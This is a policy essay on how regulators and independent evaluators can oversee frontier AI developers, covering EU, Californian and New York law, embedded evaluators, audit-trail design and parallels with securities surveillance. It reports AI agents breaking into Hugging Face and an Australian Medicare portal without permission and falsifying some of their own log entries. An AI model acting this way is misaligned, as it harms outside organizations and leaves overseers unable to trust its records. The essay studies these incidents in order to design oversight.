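Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission block a release on preliminary evidence of a breach, before opening formal proceedings. Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same cap applies whether a developer breaks a safety rule, refuses access or gives a misleading answer. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

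So far the AI Office has publicly used only the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reports in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that they went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In September a Commission spokesman warned that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models," as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

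In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the requests followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents (systems that take a series of actions by themselves to reach a goal) had entered other organizations' computers without permission. The AI Office had already found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were separate from the August ones. The AI Office reported on its enforcement work to an advisory forum on 16 November (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026), but the Commission does not appear to have announced any model evaluation or fine.

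Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Huxiu argues that this leaves a gap where the worst incidents of 2026 happened, in tests of unreleased models. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, reads the law slightly differently. He notes that some duties apply while a company is developing a model for sale, but that systems meant only for internal use remain largely outside any formal regime.

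The exclusion makes sense for a university team with a prototype, but less so for a company that runs thousands of copies of an unreleased model with access to outside networks. The AI Office can still ask such a company how it manages the risks of the models it sells, and may learn a good deal about its unreleased ones from the answer. But if the company refused access to a purely internal model, the Office might have to win an argument about the definition before it could test anything.

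### State laws and voluntary agreements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. The law therefore covers some of the internal use that the EU's definition may miss, but the state receives only the developer's own summary.

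Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, a short plain description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The law does not entitle the Office of Emergency Services to test the model or see its logs. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation and can use general powers to subpoena records in an investigation.

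New York's RAISE Act follows much the same model but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. The new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The British and US institutes have no such powers. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before and after their release. Britain signed legally non-binding memorandums with both companies in 2025. These arrangements can still provide better access than a law does. A developer that wants help finding faults may let testers see an unreleased model, which California cannot require. But it can also refuse access when the findings are likely to be embarrassing.

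| | EU AI Office | California | New York, from January 2027 | UK institute and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Safety and technical documents, plus anything needed to judge compliance | Published safety plan and model reports, summaries of internal risks | Published safety plan and model reports | By agreement |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | By agreement |
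| Model access | Yes, for an evaluation | No | No | By agreement, often before release |
| Internal logs | On request, if relevant to compliance or an evaluation | Only through an investigation | Only through an investigation | By agreement |
| Weights | Yes, if the evaluation calls for them | No | No | No right to them |
| Deadline | Set in each request; incidents without undue delay | 15 days for incidents, 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours for incidents | None in law |
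| Maximum penalty for refusing | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

The penalties differ so much that they probably affect behavior differently. A large developer could pay California's maximum fine many times over with little effect on its finances, so SB 53 relies more on embarrassment and the threat of a lawsuit. A fine of 3% of turnover would matter to any company, but the AI Office has yet to show that it can bring a case that courts will uphold.

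### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account. Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and was under contract to METR. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published on 26 August, about six weeks after the period they studied. The SEC and the CFTC took almost five months to report on the flash crash, though they had to explain a whole market and the METR team had seven questions to answer.

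The team's two main sources both came from OpenAI's systems: a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The team originally had two days on site. Its first draft raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so OpenAI invited the team back. Its second draft noted that the records were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back again and provided a fuller set.

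OpenAI also set the terms, including the dates the team could study, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later one on OpenAI's own computers. The company's handling of the incident was also out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the team's private version had more than 100. The team said OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the records.

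Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They said this had affected some of their judgment calls while editing, but they stood by their findings. A public investigator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

No AI oversight body could have forced OpenAI to produce the same transcripts in July. The EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August, between the team's first and second visits. After that, the AI Office could have requested the transcripts under threat of a fine, but one of the models involved was internal, so OpenAI could have argued that the AI Act did not cover that model. The British institute and CAISI could only ask for the transcripts, and New York's law was not yet in force.

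California's position is less clear. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI would have had to decide whether the incident met that description. Even if the incident did, the law would have entitled the state only to a short, plain statement, which the state could have kept confidential. The Attorney General could have subpoenaed more, but only by opening an investigation.

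Breaking into someone's computers can also be a crime, so prosecutors could have sought OpenAI's records through a grand jury. They would have been looking for a person or company to charge, and charges usually depend on intent. An oversight body would want to know why the safeguards failed and whether the same thing could happen at another developer, even if nobody had committed an offense.

### Why Australia learned of the Medicare breach in September

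An OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 19 June 2026, Australian time. The Australian government learned of this from OpenAI on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Cause of delay | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
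| OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI had recorded it but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The agency that runs Medicare had not told the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident led it to review earlier runs, of which there were billions. It then waited to disclose the breach until it could give a detailed account, and later acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

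The notice went to an inbox for public reports of security problems. The agency, Services Australia, had a cybersecurity center working around the clock, but staff checked this inbox only once a day. They read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, after a weekend.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If California's 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. New York's 72-hour limit would have moved that date to 15 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because both start when the developer discovers or identifies an incident. Under either law, the report would have gone to a US state, which would have had to think to tell Australia.

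So a government that wants early warning also needs developers to look for incidents, and has to give them somewhere to send reports. Publishing a contact address that somebody monitors day and night would cost little. Making a company search its records is harder, because an official would need to know what those records contain.

### What an audit trail for AI agents would need

An audit trail for agents would record each action an agent takes outside the model, such as opening a file, running a program or sending a request to a website. Each record would need to identify the model's exact version, its settings and the person or team running it. The settings matter because the agent that entered the Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the model's name alone would not have explained much.

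The records also have to connect one system to another, since an agent may start a second agent or act on someone else's computer. The Consolidated Audit Trail solved a similar problem by having both sides of a transfer report the same number. In the invented example below, a wholesaler asks an agent to collect freight prices. The agent has permission only to read public web pages, and its requests go through a gateway, a separate computer that controls its internet connection.

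| Time (UTC) | Whose record | Event | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02.110 | Developer | Agent starts on model M4, version 212, with standard safeguards and permission to read web pages | Operator 51, run A7 |
| 09:16:30.482 | Developer | Agent starts a helper with the same permission | Run A7, run B3 |
| 09:16:41.905 | Developer | Helper asks to open a price page | Run B3, action 19 |
| 09:16:41.921 | Gateway | Sends a file to a freight company's website | Action 19, request Q88 |
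| 09:16:42.060 | Freight company | Receives a file | Request Q88 |

Suppose the freight company finds the strange file and reports request Q88. The gateway's record connects Q88 to action 19, which leads to helper B3, then to agent A7 and the wholesaler's account. An investigator can also detect an error in the developer's own record, but only by comparing it with the gateway's. The developer's record shows the helper opening a page, while the gateway's shows that it sent a file. The software may have logged the wrong action, or the agent may have falsified the entry.

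Wijk and colleagues found some falsified entries, all on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The gateway and its log therefore need to run on a machine the agent cannot change. The team also had to reconstruct the times of the agents' messages, which would have been unnecessary if each system had stamped its records from a common clock.

To reveal later tampering, the log could include a hash with each entry, like the codes that brokers compute from Social Security numbers. If eₙ is the nth entry and H is the hash function, then

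hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Each code depends on the one before it, so altering entry 500 would change code 500 and every code after it. The developer could hide the change by recomputing the rest of the chain, so it would have to send the latest code to an outside body at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. The outside body could then check the log without having held the records. This method protects entries only after the system has written them, so it cannot detect an event that the system never logged.

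Storing the basic records would be cheap. If a developer's agents took a billion actions a day and each record took up a kilobyte, a year of records would fill 365 terabytes and cost about $7,300 a month to keep, at $20 per terabyte per month. The Consolidated Audit Trail takes in almost 800 times as many events a day. Full transcripts would need much more space, but they would matter mainly for runs that somebody had reason to investigate.

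Keeping records for 30 days would not have been enough to investigate the Medicare breach, which OpenAI took 54 days to record. The EU can normally fine a developer up to five years after a violation, so keeping the record of actions for five years would let investigators use that whole period. Users' prompts and uploaded files are far more sensitive than the record of actions. A developer could store them separately and delete them after a few months unless an investigator asked it to preserve those from a particular run.

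The freight company would learn little from the numbers in the example, because only the developer could connect Q88 to a customer. But a full set of an operator's actions might reveal its business plans, or a person's illness, even without a name. Officials would need a reason for each search and would have to log it.

The July regulation complicates this for the EU, because the Commission can make a developer switch off logging of the Commission's tests. That stops the developer from learning the test questions, but it would also leave a gap in the developer's audit trail. The Commission should therefore keep its own record, which would protect its testers if a developer later accused them of taking something.

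An audit trail kept by developers would also miss models that people download and run on their own computers, so someone could avoid the record by switching to one of these. The trail would still cover the developers' most advanced systems, which outsiders cannot run themselves.

### Proposals for logging and continuous supervision

After the Hugging Face incident, METR urged AI companies to log cases of agent misbehavior systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, The Decoder reported. It wanted independent researchers to carry out these investigations, or at least review them. A log of known incidents would be much smaller than a record of every action and easier to start. But a company can only log the incidents it notices, and in the Medicare case OpenAI took almost two months to notice one.

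Mehta proposes a common format for reports about systems that developers use internally. Each developer would state where it was using the system, what evidence it had of a dangerous ability or failure, and which access controls and monitoring were in place. A public coordinator would sort the reports by severity and send them to expert groups on subjects such as cybersecurity or biology. He suggests starting with a voluntary pilot and revising the format at least once a year. The securities regulators' experience supports agreeing on a format early, since the SEC spent most of the summer of 2010 dealing with incompatible records.

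Mehta's proposal also adjusts testing hours for the level of access testers had. An hour with full access to a model's weights would count as one hour, and an hour through an ordinary API would count as 0.2, so 500 hours of API testing would count as 100 hours with full access. Mehta calls these numbers placeholders, and nobody has shown that the ratio is five to one. But a body that publishes how long it tested a model should also say what access it had, because the hours alone can make a shallow test look thorough.

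Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional checks are not enough for regulators to oversee agents or step in when necessary. An agent can behave differently as its tools and surroundings change, so a test at release may be a poor guide to its behavior three months later. The alternative is continuous supervision, in which officials receive regular data from a company, question its staff and investigate more closely when something looks wrong. Bank supervisors already work this way. The EU's July regulation provides for developers to share information in real time or close to it, but it covers only how they share it and creates no general duty to supply such a feed.

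Staff would be the largest cost. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank groups. Teams of that size for five AI developers would require 75 to 100 people, about as many as the British institute employs and roughly twice what CAISI's budget could pay for. A fee on developers could cover this, as fees do in finance. But people who spend years with one company may come to see its problems as the company does. A supervisor would therefore have to rotate its staff, and would lose some of the knowledge that justified a permanent team.

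Reading the records would also be expensive. METR's $400,000 of model use comes to about $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, although some of it paid for experiments and for analyzing messages. Nobody could spend that much on each of the billions of runs OpenAI reviewed. A supervisor would have to start with simple checks on the basic records, such as whether an agent contacted a website outside its permissions, and save detailed reading for the few runs that failed them. Wijk and colleagues found that the AI agents helping them were often unreliable, so people would still have to check the important conclusions.

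Developers also have reasons for secrecy. A model's written reasoning can reveal how a company trained it, and OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited what METR could quote. Trading firms made a similar argument about source code. A supervisor could reduce the risk by reading transcripts on the developer's premises and taking away only its notes, as the METR team largely did. But officials would then be working on computers the developer controlled, so they would need a right to copy records when they suspected that the company might alter or delete them.

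User privacy is the strongest objection to logging everything. People share their email, medical questions and company files with agents, and a government database of all this would be far more intrusive than a record of share orders. But both 2026 incidents happened while OpenAI was training or testing its own agents, and those runs need not contain customer data. A law could start by requiring complete logs of internal runs that can reach the internet. That would leave out most private conversations and cover the kind of run in which OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face and Medicare.

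## Who builds and runs the tools: regulator, industry or outside evaluator

A public body with the right to see records still needs people to build and run the software that reads them. In the US, the industry body FINRA does most of the market surveillance, and the SEC rented its MIDAS data system from a contractor. Australia and Britain gave market surveillance to public regulators. In AI, outside evaluators now do some of the closest examination, and developers have begun to let them into their offices.

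| | Industry body (FINRA) | Public regulator (ASIC, FCA) | Contractor (MIDAS) | Outside evaluator (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Brokers and exchanges | Mostly the firms it regulates | The SEC | Donors, with free use of models from developers |
| Who hires | FINRA | The regulator | The supplier | The evaluator |
| Who holds the data | FINRA | The regulator | The supplier | Mostly the developer |
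| Who answers for failure | FINRA, to the SEC | The regulator, to the government and parliament | The SEC | The evaluator, but to no public body |

### FINRA's resources and its critics

FINRA is a private nonprofit company, formed in 2007 when a brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join it and pay its fees, and exchanges pay it to watch their markets. It employs roughly 4,000 people, about as many as the SEC had in January 2026. Federal pay scales do not apply to its staff, and its chief executive has earned more than $2 million a year, around ten times the salary of the SEC's chairman.

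FINRA's independence from the federal budget also helped it modernize early. By 2016 it had moved most of its surveillance from its own data centers to Amazon's cloud, where it could rent extra computers on busy days. In 2018 its busiest day brought twice as many market events as the average day, so machines bought to handle the peak would have been half idle most of the time. Amazon, which had an interest in advertising the result, reported that FINRA expected to save up to $20 million a year.

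Critics object that brokers fund FINRA, which polices them, and hold seats on its board, although members from outside the industry outnumber them. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover FINRA, and courts generally protect it from lawsuits over its regulatory decisions. The SEC is the main check on FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2011 the SEC ordered FINRA to improve its internal controls after the head of a FINRA regional office altered records shortly before SEC inspectors received them. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

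These checks exist because the law requires brokers to join FINRA and lets the SEC overrule it. AI developers could set up an association with equally good pay and computers, but without a similar law, any member could leave if it disliked a finding.

### Public surveillance in Australia and Britain

The Australian Securities Exchange supervised trading on its own market until 1 August 2010, when the government transferred the work to the securities regulator, ASIC. The exchange was a listed company that earned fees from the brokers it supervised, and it was about to face a competitor whose customers it could hardly supervise fairly.

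ASIC started with SMARTS, a commercial surveillance package. It replaced its main supplier within about three years, moving in 2013 to a new system based on software from First Derivatives, a Northern Irish company that also supplied banks and trading firms. The SEC has never chosen to replace its main supplier for MIDAS. ASIC ran the surveillance and decided what to buy, but it did not write the software.

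Official reviews have been more critical of ASIC's technology in general. In 2022 the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority, which the Australian government set up to review its financial regulators, found ASIC generally effective in the areas it examined but urged the regulator to improve its data and technology. That review covered ASIC's supervision of companies broadly, so it provides little evidence about the trading system.

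Britain's FCA receives a report on each reportable transaction by the end of the next working day. It built its own system, the Market Data Processor, to handle these reports when new EU rules took effect in January 2018. When Britain left the EU's single market three years later, the FCA also had to run its own version of the EU database of securities whose trades firms must report.

Owning the system did not guarantee good data. In March 2019 the FCA fined UBS £27.6 million for errors affecting about 136 million reports and Goldman Sachs £34.3 million for errors affecting about 220 million, with both sets of errors dating back to 2007. Reporting is also costly for firms. In November 2025 the FCA proposed changes that it expected to save them more than £100 million a year, including cutting the number of fields in each report from 65 to 52.

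The FCA is a public regulator, but it raises its money from the firms it regulates and sets its own pay. A government can therefore give a public body two of FINRA's main advantages without handing the work to the industry. The main objection to public bodies is harder to avoid. They tend to hire slowly, and a change of government can freeze their recruitment, as happened at the SEC.

### What an agency needs before it outsources

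A contractor can supply tools quickly, but the agency needs its own staff to specify the work. If the agency asks only for a tool to "detect dangerous behavior," the contractor could deliver almost anything. An engineer on the agency's staff could instead list the behaviors, describe the records the software will receive and set the highest error rate the agency will accept.

Agency staff also have to check the tools that suppliers deliver. Suppose a supplier promises that its software classifies 95% of AI agents' transcripts correctly. The agency could have its own experts classify 200 transcripts and compare their answers with the software's. The two should agree on about 190 transcripts if the promise is true, but only about 170 if the software's real accuracy is 85%, and chance would rarely move that second figure by more than ten. At an hour per transcript, the check would take one person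 five weeks.

Finally, the agency has to be able to leave its contractor. For that it needs a copy of the data, which the SEC apparently lacked with MIDAS, ownership of the test questions, and people who can run the old and new systems side by side before switching. All of this takes perhaps a handful of engineers. If the agency cannot hire them, it may not find out why a contractor's product failed, even though it will still get the blame.

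### Test software and computing at the AI bodies

The UK AI Security Institute wrote its own test software, Inspect, and has let anyone use it free since May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a solver that controls how the model works on them and which tools it may use, and a scorer that grades the results. A tester can run the same tasks on another company's model, or give the model better tools and keep the grading the same. Inspect can also confine an agent to an isolated computer.

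METR built Hawk, a platform for running Inspect tests on many cloud computers at once. The *june 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that METR released Hawk as open-source software for others to use, including at least one government unit. Open-source release makes a public body less dependent on any one supplier, though the body still needs engineers to maintain its own copy.

The institute also has priority access to public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 specialized AI chips. These are useful for its own research and for testing models whose weights anyone can download. They don't help with testing closed models, which run on the developer's computers, and that testing stops if the developer cuts the connection.

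CAISI's best-known evaluation, from September 2025, covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports evaluating models' abilities. METR wrote 12 in partnership with developers, and the other three cover downloadable Chinese models.

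The EU AI Office pays for some of the expertise it lacks. In July 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, divided into six lots on subjects such as cyberattacks and loss of control. METR provides technical assistance to the office, is a partner of the British institute, and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Few groups have this kind of experience, so regulators often have to take advice from people who also need the developers' goodwill.

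### Why developers let evaluators in

Until recently, most outside testers saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing this late could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it. The danger also depends on how the company monitors the model, which a tester cannot learn from the model alone.

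In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise that month. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic.

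OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. Each has a narrower task.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
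| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

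Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for analyzing what models do.

Apollo's team is the same size as METR's at Anthropic and will stay for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has only six weeks, beginning in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, along with their unedited written reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

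Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole program in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By her reading, only two of the four assessors could talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

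OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. A pilot is a reasonable start, and no law required OpenAI to do even this. But requiring approval for conversations is a serious restriction, because an employee with a concern would have to alert OpenAI before raising it with assessors. In 2010 the SEC learned things from interviews that no order record showed, and it did not need the trading firms' permission to hold those interviews.

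### What evaluators can publish

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can remove much of the evidence for them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

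METR could disclose that these redactions existed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. This requires a lot of trust, because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

There is some evidence that METR uses its freedom. On the same day, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. A company would probably prefer to keep such a judgment private, yet METR published it while its team was working in Anthropic's offices.

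OpenAI's agreements also allow redactions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot do so just because a finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

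The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models matters more, because one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was internal. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, the full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would not see the result. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, so this is better than reporting only to them. But the committee is not a public authority, and the agreement does not require that a regulator receive a copy.

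Developers also want time to fix the problems assessors find before those findings are published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles give developers this time. A delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could use, but less sense for a finding that a company ignored its own safety rules, since publishing that would not help an attacker.

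### How independent the evaluators are

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, such conflicts might require METR to withdraw.

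METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is evidence that friendly relations don't make its reports worthless. Its lack of authority is a harder objection to answer. A bank supervisor can demand a document and penalize a bank that withholds it, and the bank cannot end the supervision. Anthropic and OpenAI let their evaluators in voluntarily and can presumably stop doing so. Losing the evaluators would embarrass the companies, which gives METR some leverage, but that leverage would be weakest when a company had something more damaging to hide.

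Funding is another possible source of conflicts of interest. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Transluce is not taking payment for the OpenAI pilot either, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions. A critic could suspect Transluce of favoring Anthropic or of being too harsh on its rival OpenAI. Transluce publishes the figures, owns no shares in developers, and bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating its systems. These precautions are sensible, but part of Transluce's funding still comes from developers' employees.

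Goodfire's work may make models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like a contractor's, since OpenAI's researchers are its main audience. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

An evaluator that holds a developer's secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR (2026) described two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Transluce's staff will work on OpenAI's premises and devices, which reduces the risk of a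 leak but leaves the evidence with the company being examined.

### Licensing private regulators

Several proposals would keep private evaluators but place them under public control. Mehta summarizes a plan by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets." The government would decide the results it wanted, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. The regulators would compete for developers' business, and the government would audit the regulators. Mehta thinks these regulators could also report to the public coordinator he proposes, which would look for problems common to several developers.

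*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from certain lawsuits when customers misused their models. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that several private bodies could try different methods and compete on cost and technical standards.

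Competition could produce better tests, but it could also produce easier ones, and credit rating agencies are an uncomfortable precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds usually chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and a US Senate investigation later concluded that competition for this business had encouraged inflated ratings. The SEC already had a system for recognizing the agencies, but official approval alone did not prevent this. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against competition that lowers standards, but people harmed by a misused model could still lose the right to sue its developer, even if the certifier had been careless.

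A government could reduce the conflict of interest by charging every developer a fee and choosing the evaluators itself, so that developers could not pick lenient ones. It would need enough technical staff to choose well, and it would have to stop evaluators from seeking jobs or other contracts with the developers they examined.

A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would place fewer requirements on evaluators. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage overriding some state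 laws because the wording was not precise enough.

Requiring licenses could leave developers with no evaluator they are allowed to hire, because few organizations can examine an advanced model and the licensing office might be slow. But without licenses, a public body has little power over an evaluator that does poor work. US securities law takes a less demanding approach to company auditors. After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, Congress required the auditors of listed companies to register with a new oversight board. Companies still chose and paid their auditors, so the conflict of interest remained, but the board could inspect the auditors' work and bar them for serious failures.

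## What enforcement results show about the investment

The people who fund a regulator will eventually ask what its tools have achieved, whether it builds them itself or pays someone else to run them. Regulators usually answer with the cases they have brought. The SEC and the CFTC have brought some cases that would have been very hard to bring with the records they had in 2010. Their yearly case totals are weaker evidence, because the same rise or fall can have opposite causes.

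### Why case counts are hard to read

The number of cases a regulator brings in a year depends on three things:

cases = violations × share detected × share charged

The regulator knows how many cases it filed and how many suspects it decided not to charge, but not how many violations nobody noticed. The invented figures below assume that it charges everyone it catches.

| Situation | Violations | Share detected | Cases |
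|---|---|---|---|
| Before new software | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| New software, nobody deterred | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| New software, half deterred | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| New software, three-quarters deterred | 250 | 20% | 50 |
| No new software, staff cut | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

The software doubles the detection rate, but the number of cases can double, stay the same or halve. A total of 50 cases could mean that most offenders have stopped offending or that the regulator is no longer looking. Penalty totals are no easier to interpret, because one very large case can outweigh all the others in a year.

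### Cases that began with data

The best-known case built on the CAT concerns front-running, or trading ahead of someone else's large order to profit when that order moves the price. In a December complaint, the SEC (2022) accused Lawrence Billimek, a trader at a large asset manager, of telling Alan Williams, a retired financial professional, what the firm was about to trade. When the firm planned to buy a stock, Williams bought it first and sold after the firm's orders pushed up the price, often within minutes. The Justice Department, which brought criminal charges, counted more than a thousand such trades between 2016 and 2022. The SEC put the proceeds at over $47 million.

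SEC staff used the CAT to uncover Williams's trading and work out how he profited. Ordinary blue sheets could not have shown whether he or the asset manager traded first. The staff found the same sequence repeated across hundreds of securities, which made luck an implausible explanation.

CAT LLC (2026) cited the Williams case when it defended the database in a June letter to the SEC, three and a half years after the charges. Other cases probably depended on CAT data too, because the exchanges and FINRA now run much of their surveillance on it, but no public list identifies them. The Williams case alone would not justify the expense. The alleged scheme earned about $8 million a year, so the CAT would have to stop about 19 like it every year to save investors as much as its latest annual budget. That comparison leaves out people who never tried front-running because they expected to be caught.

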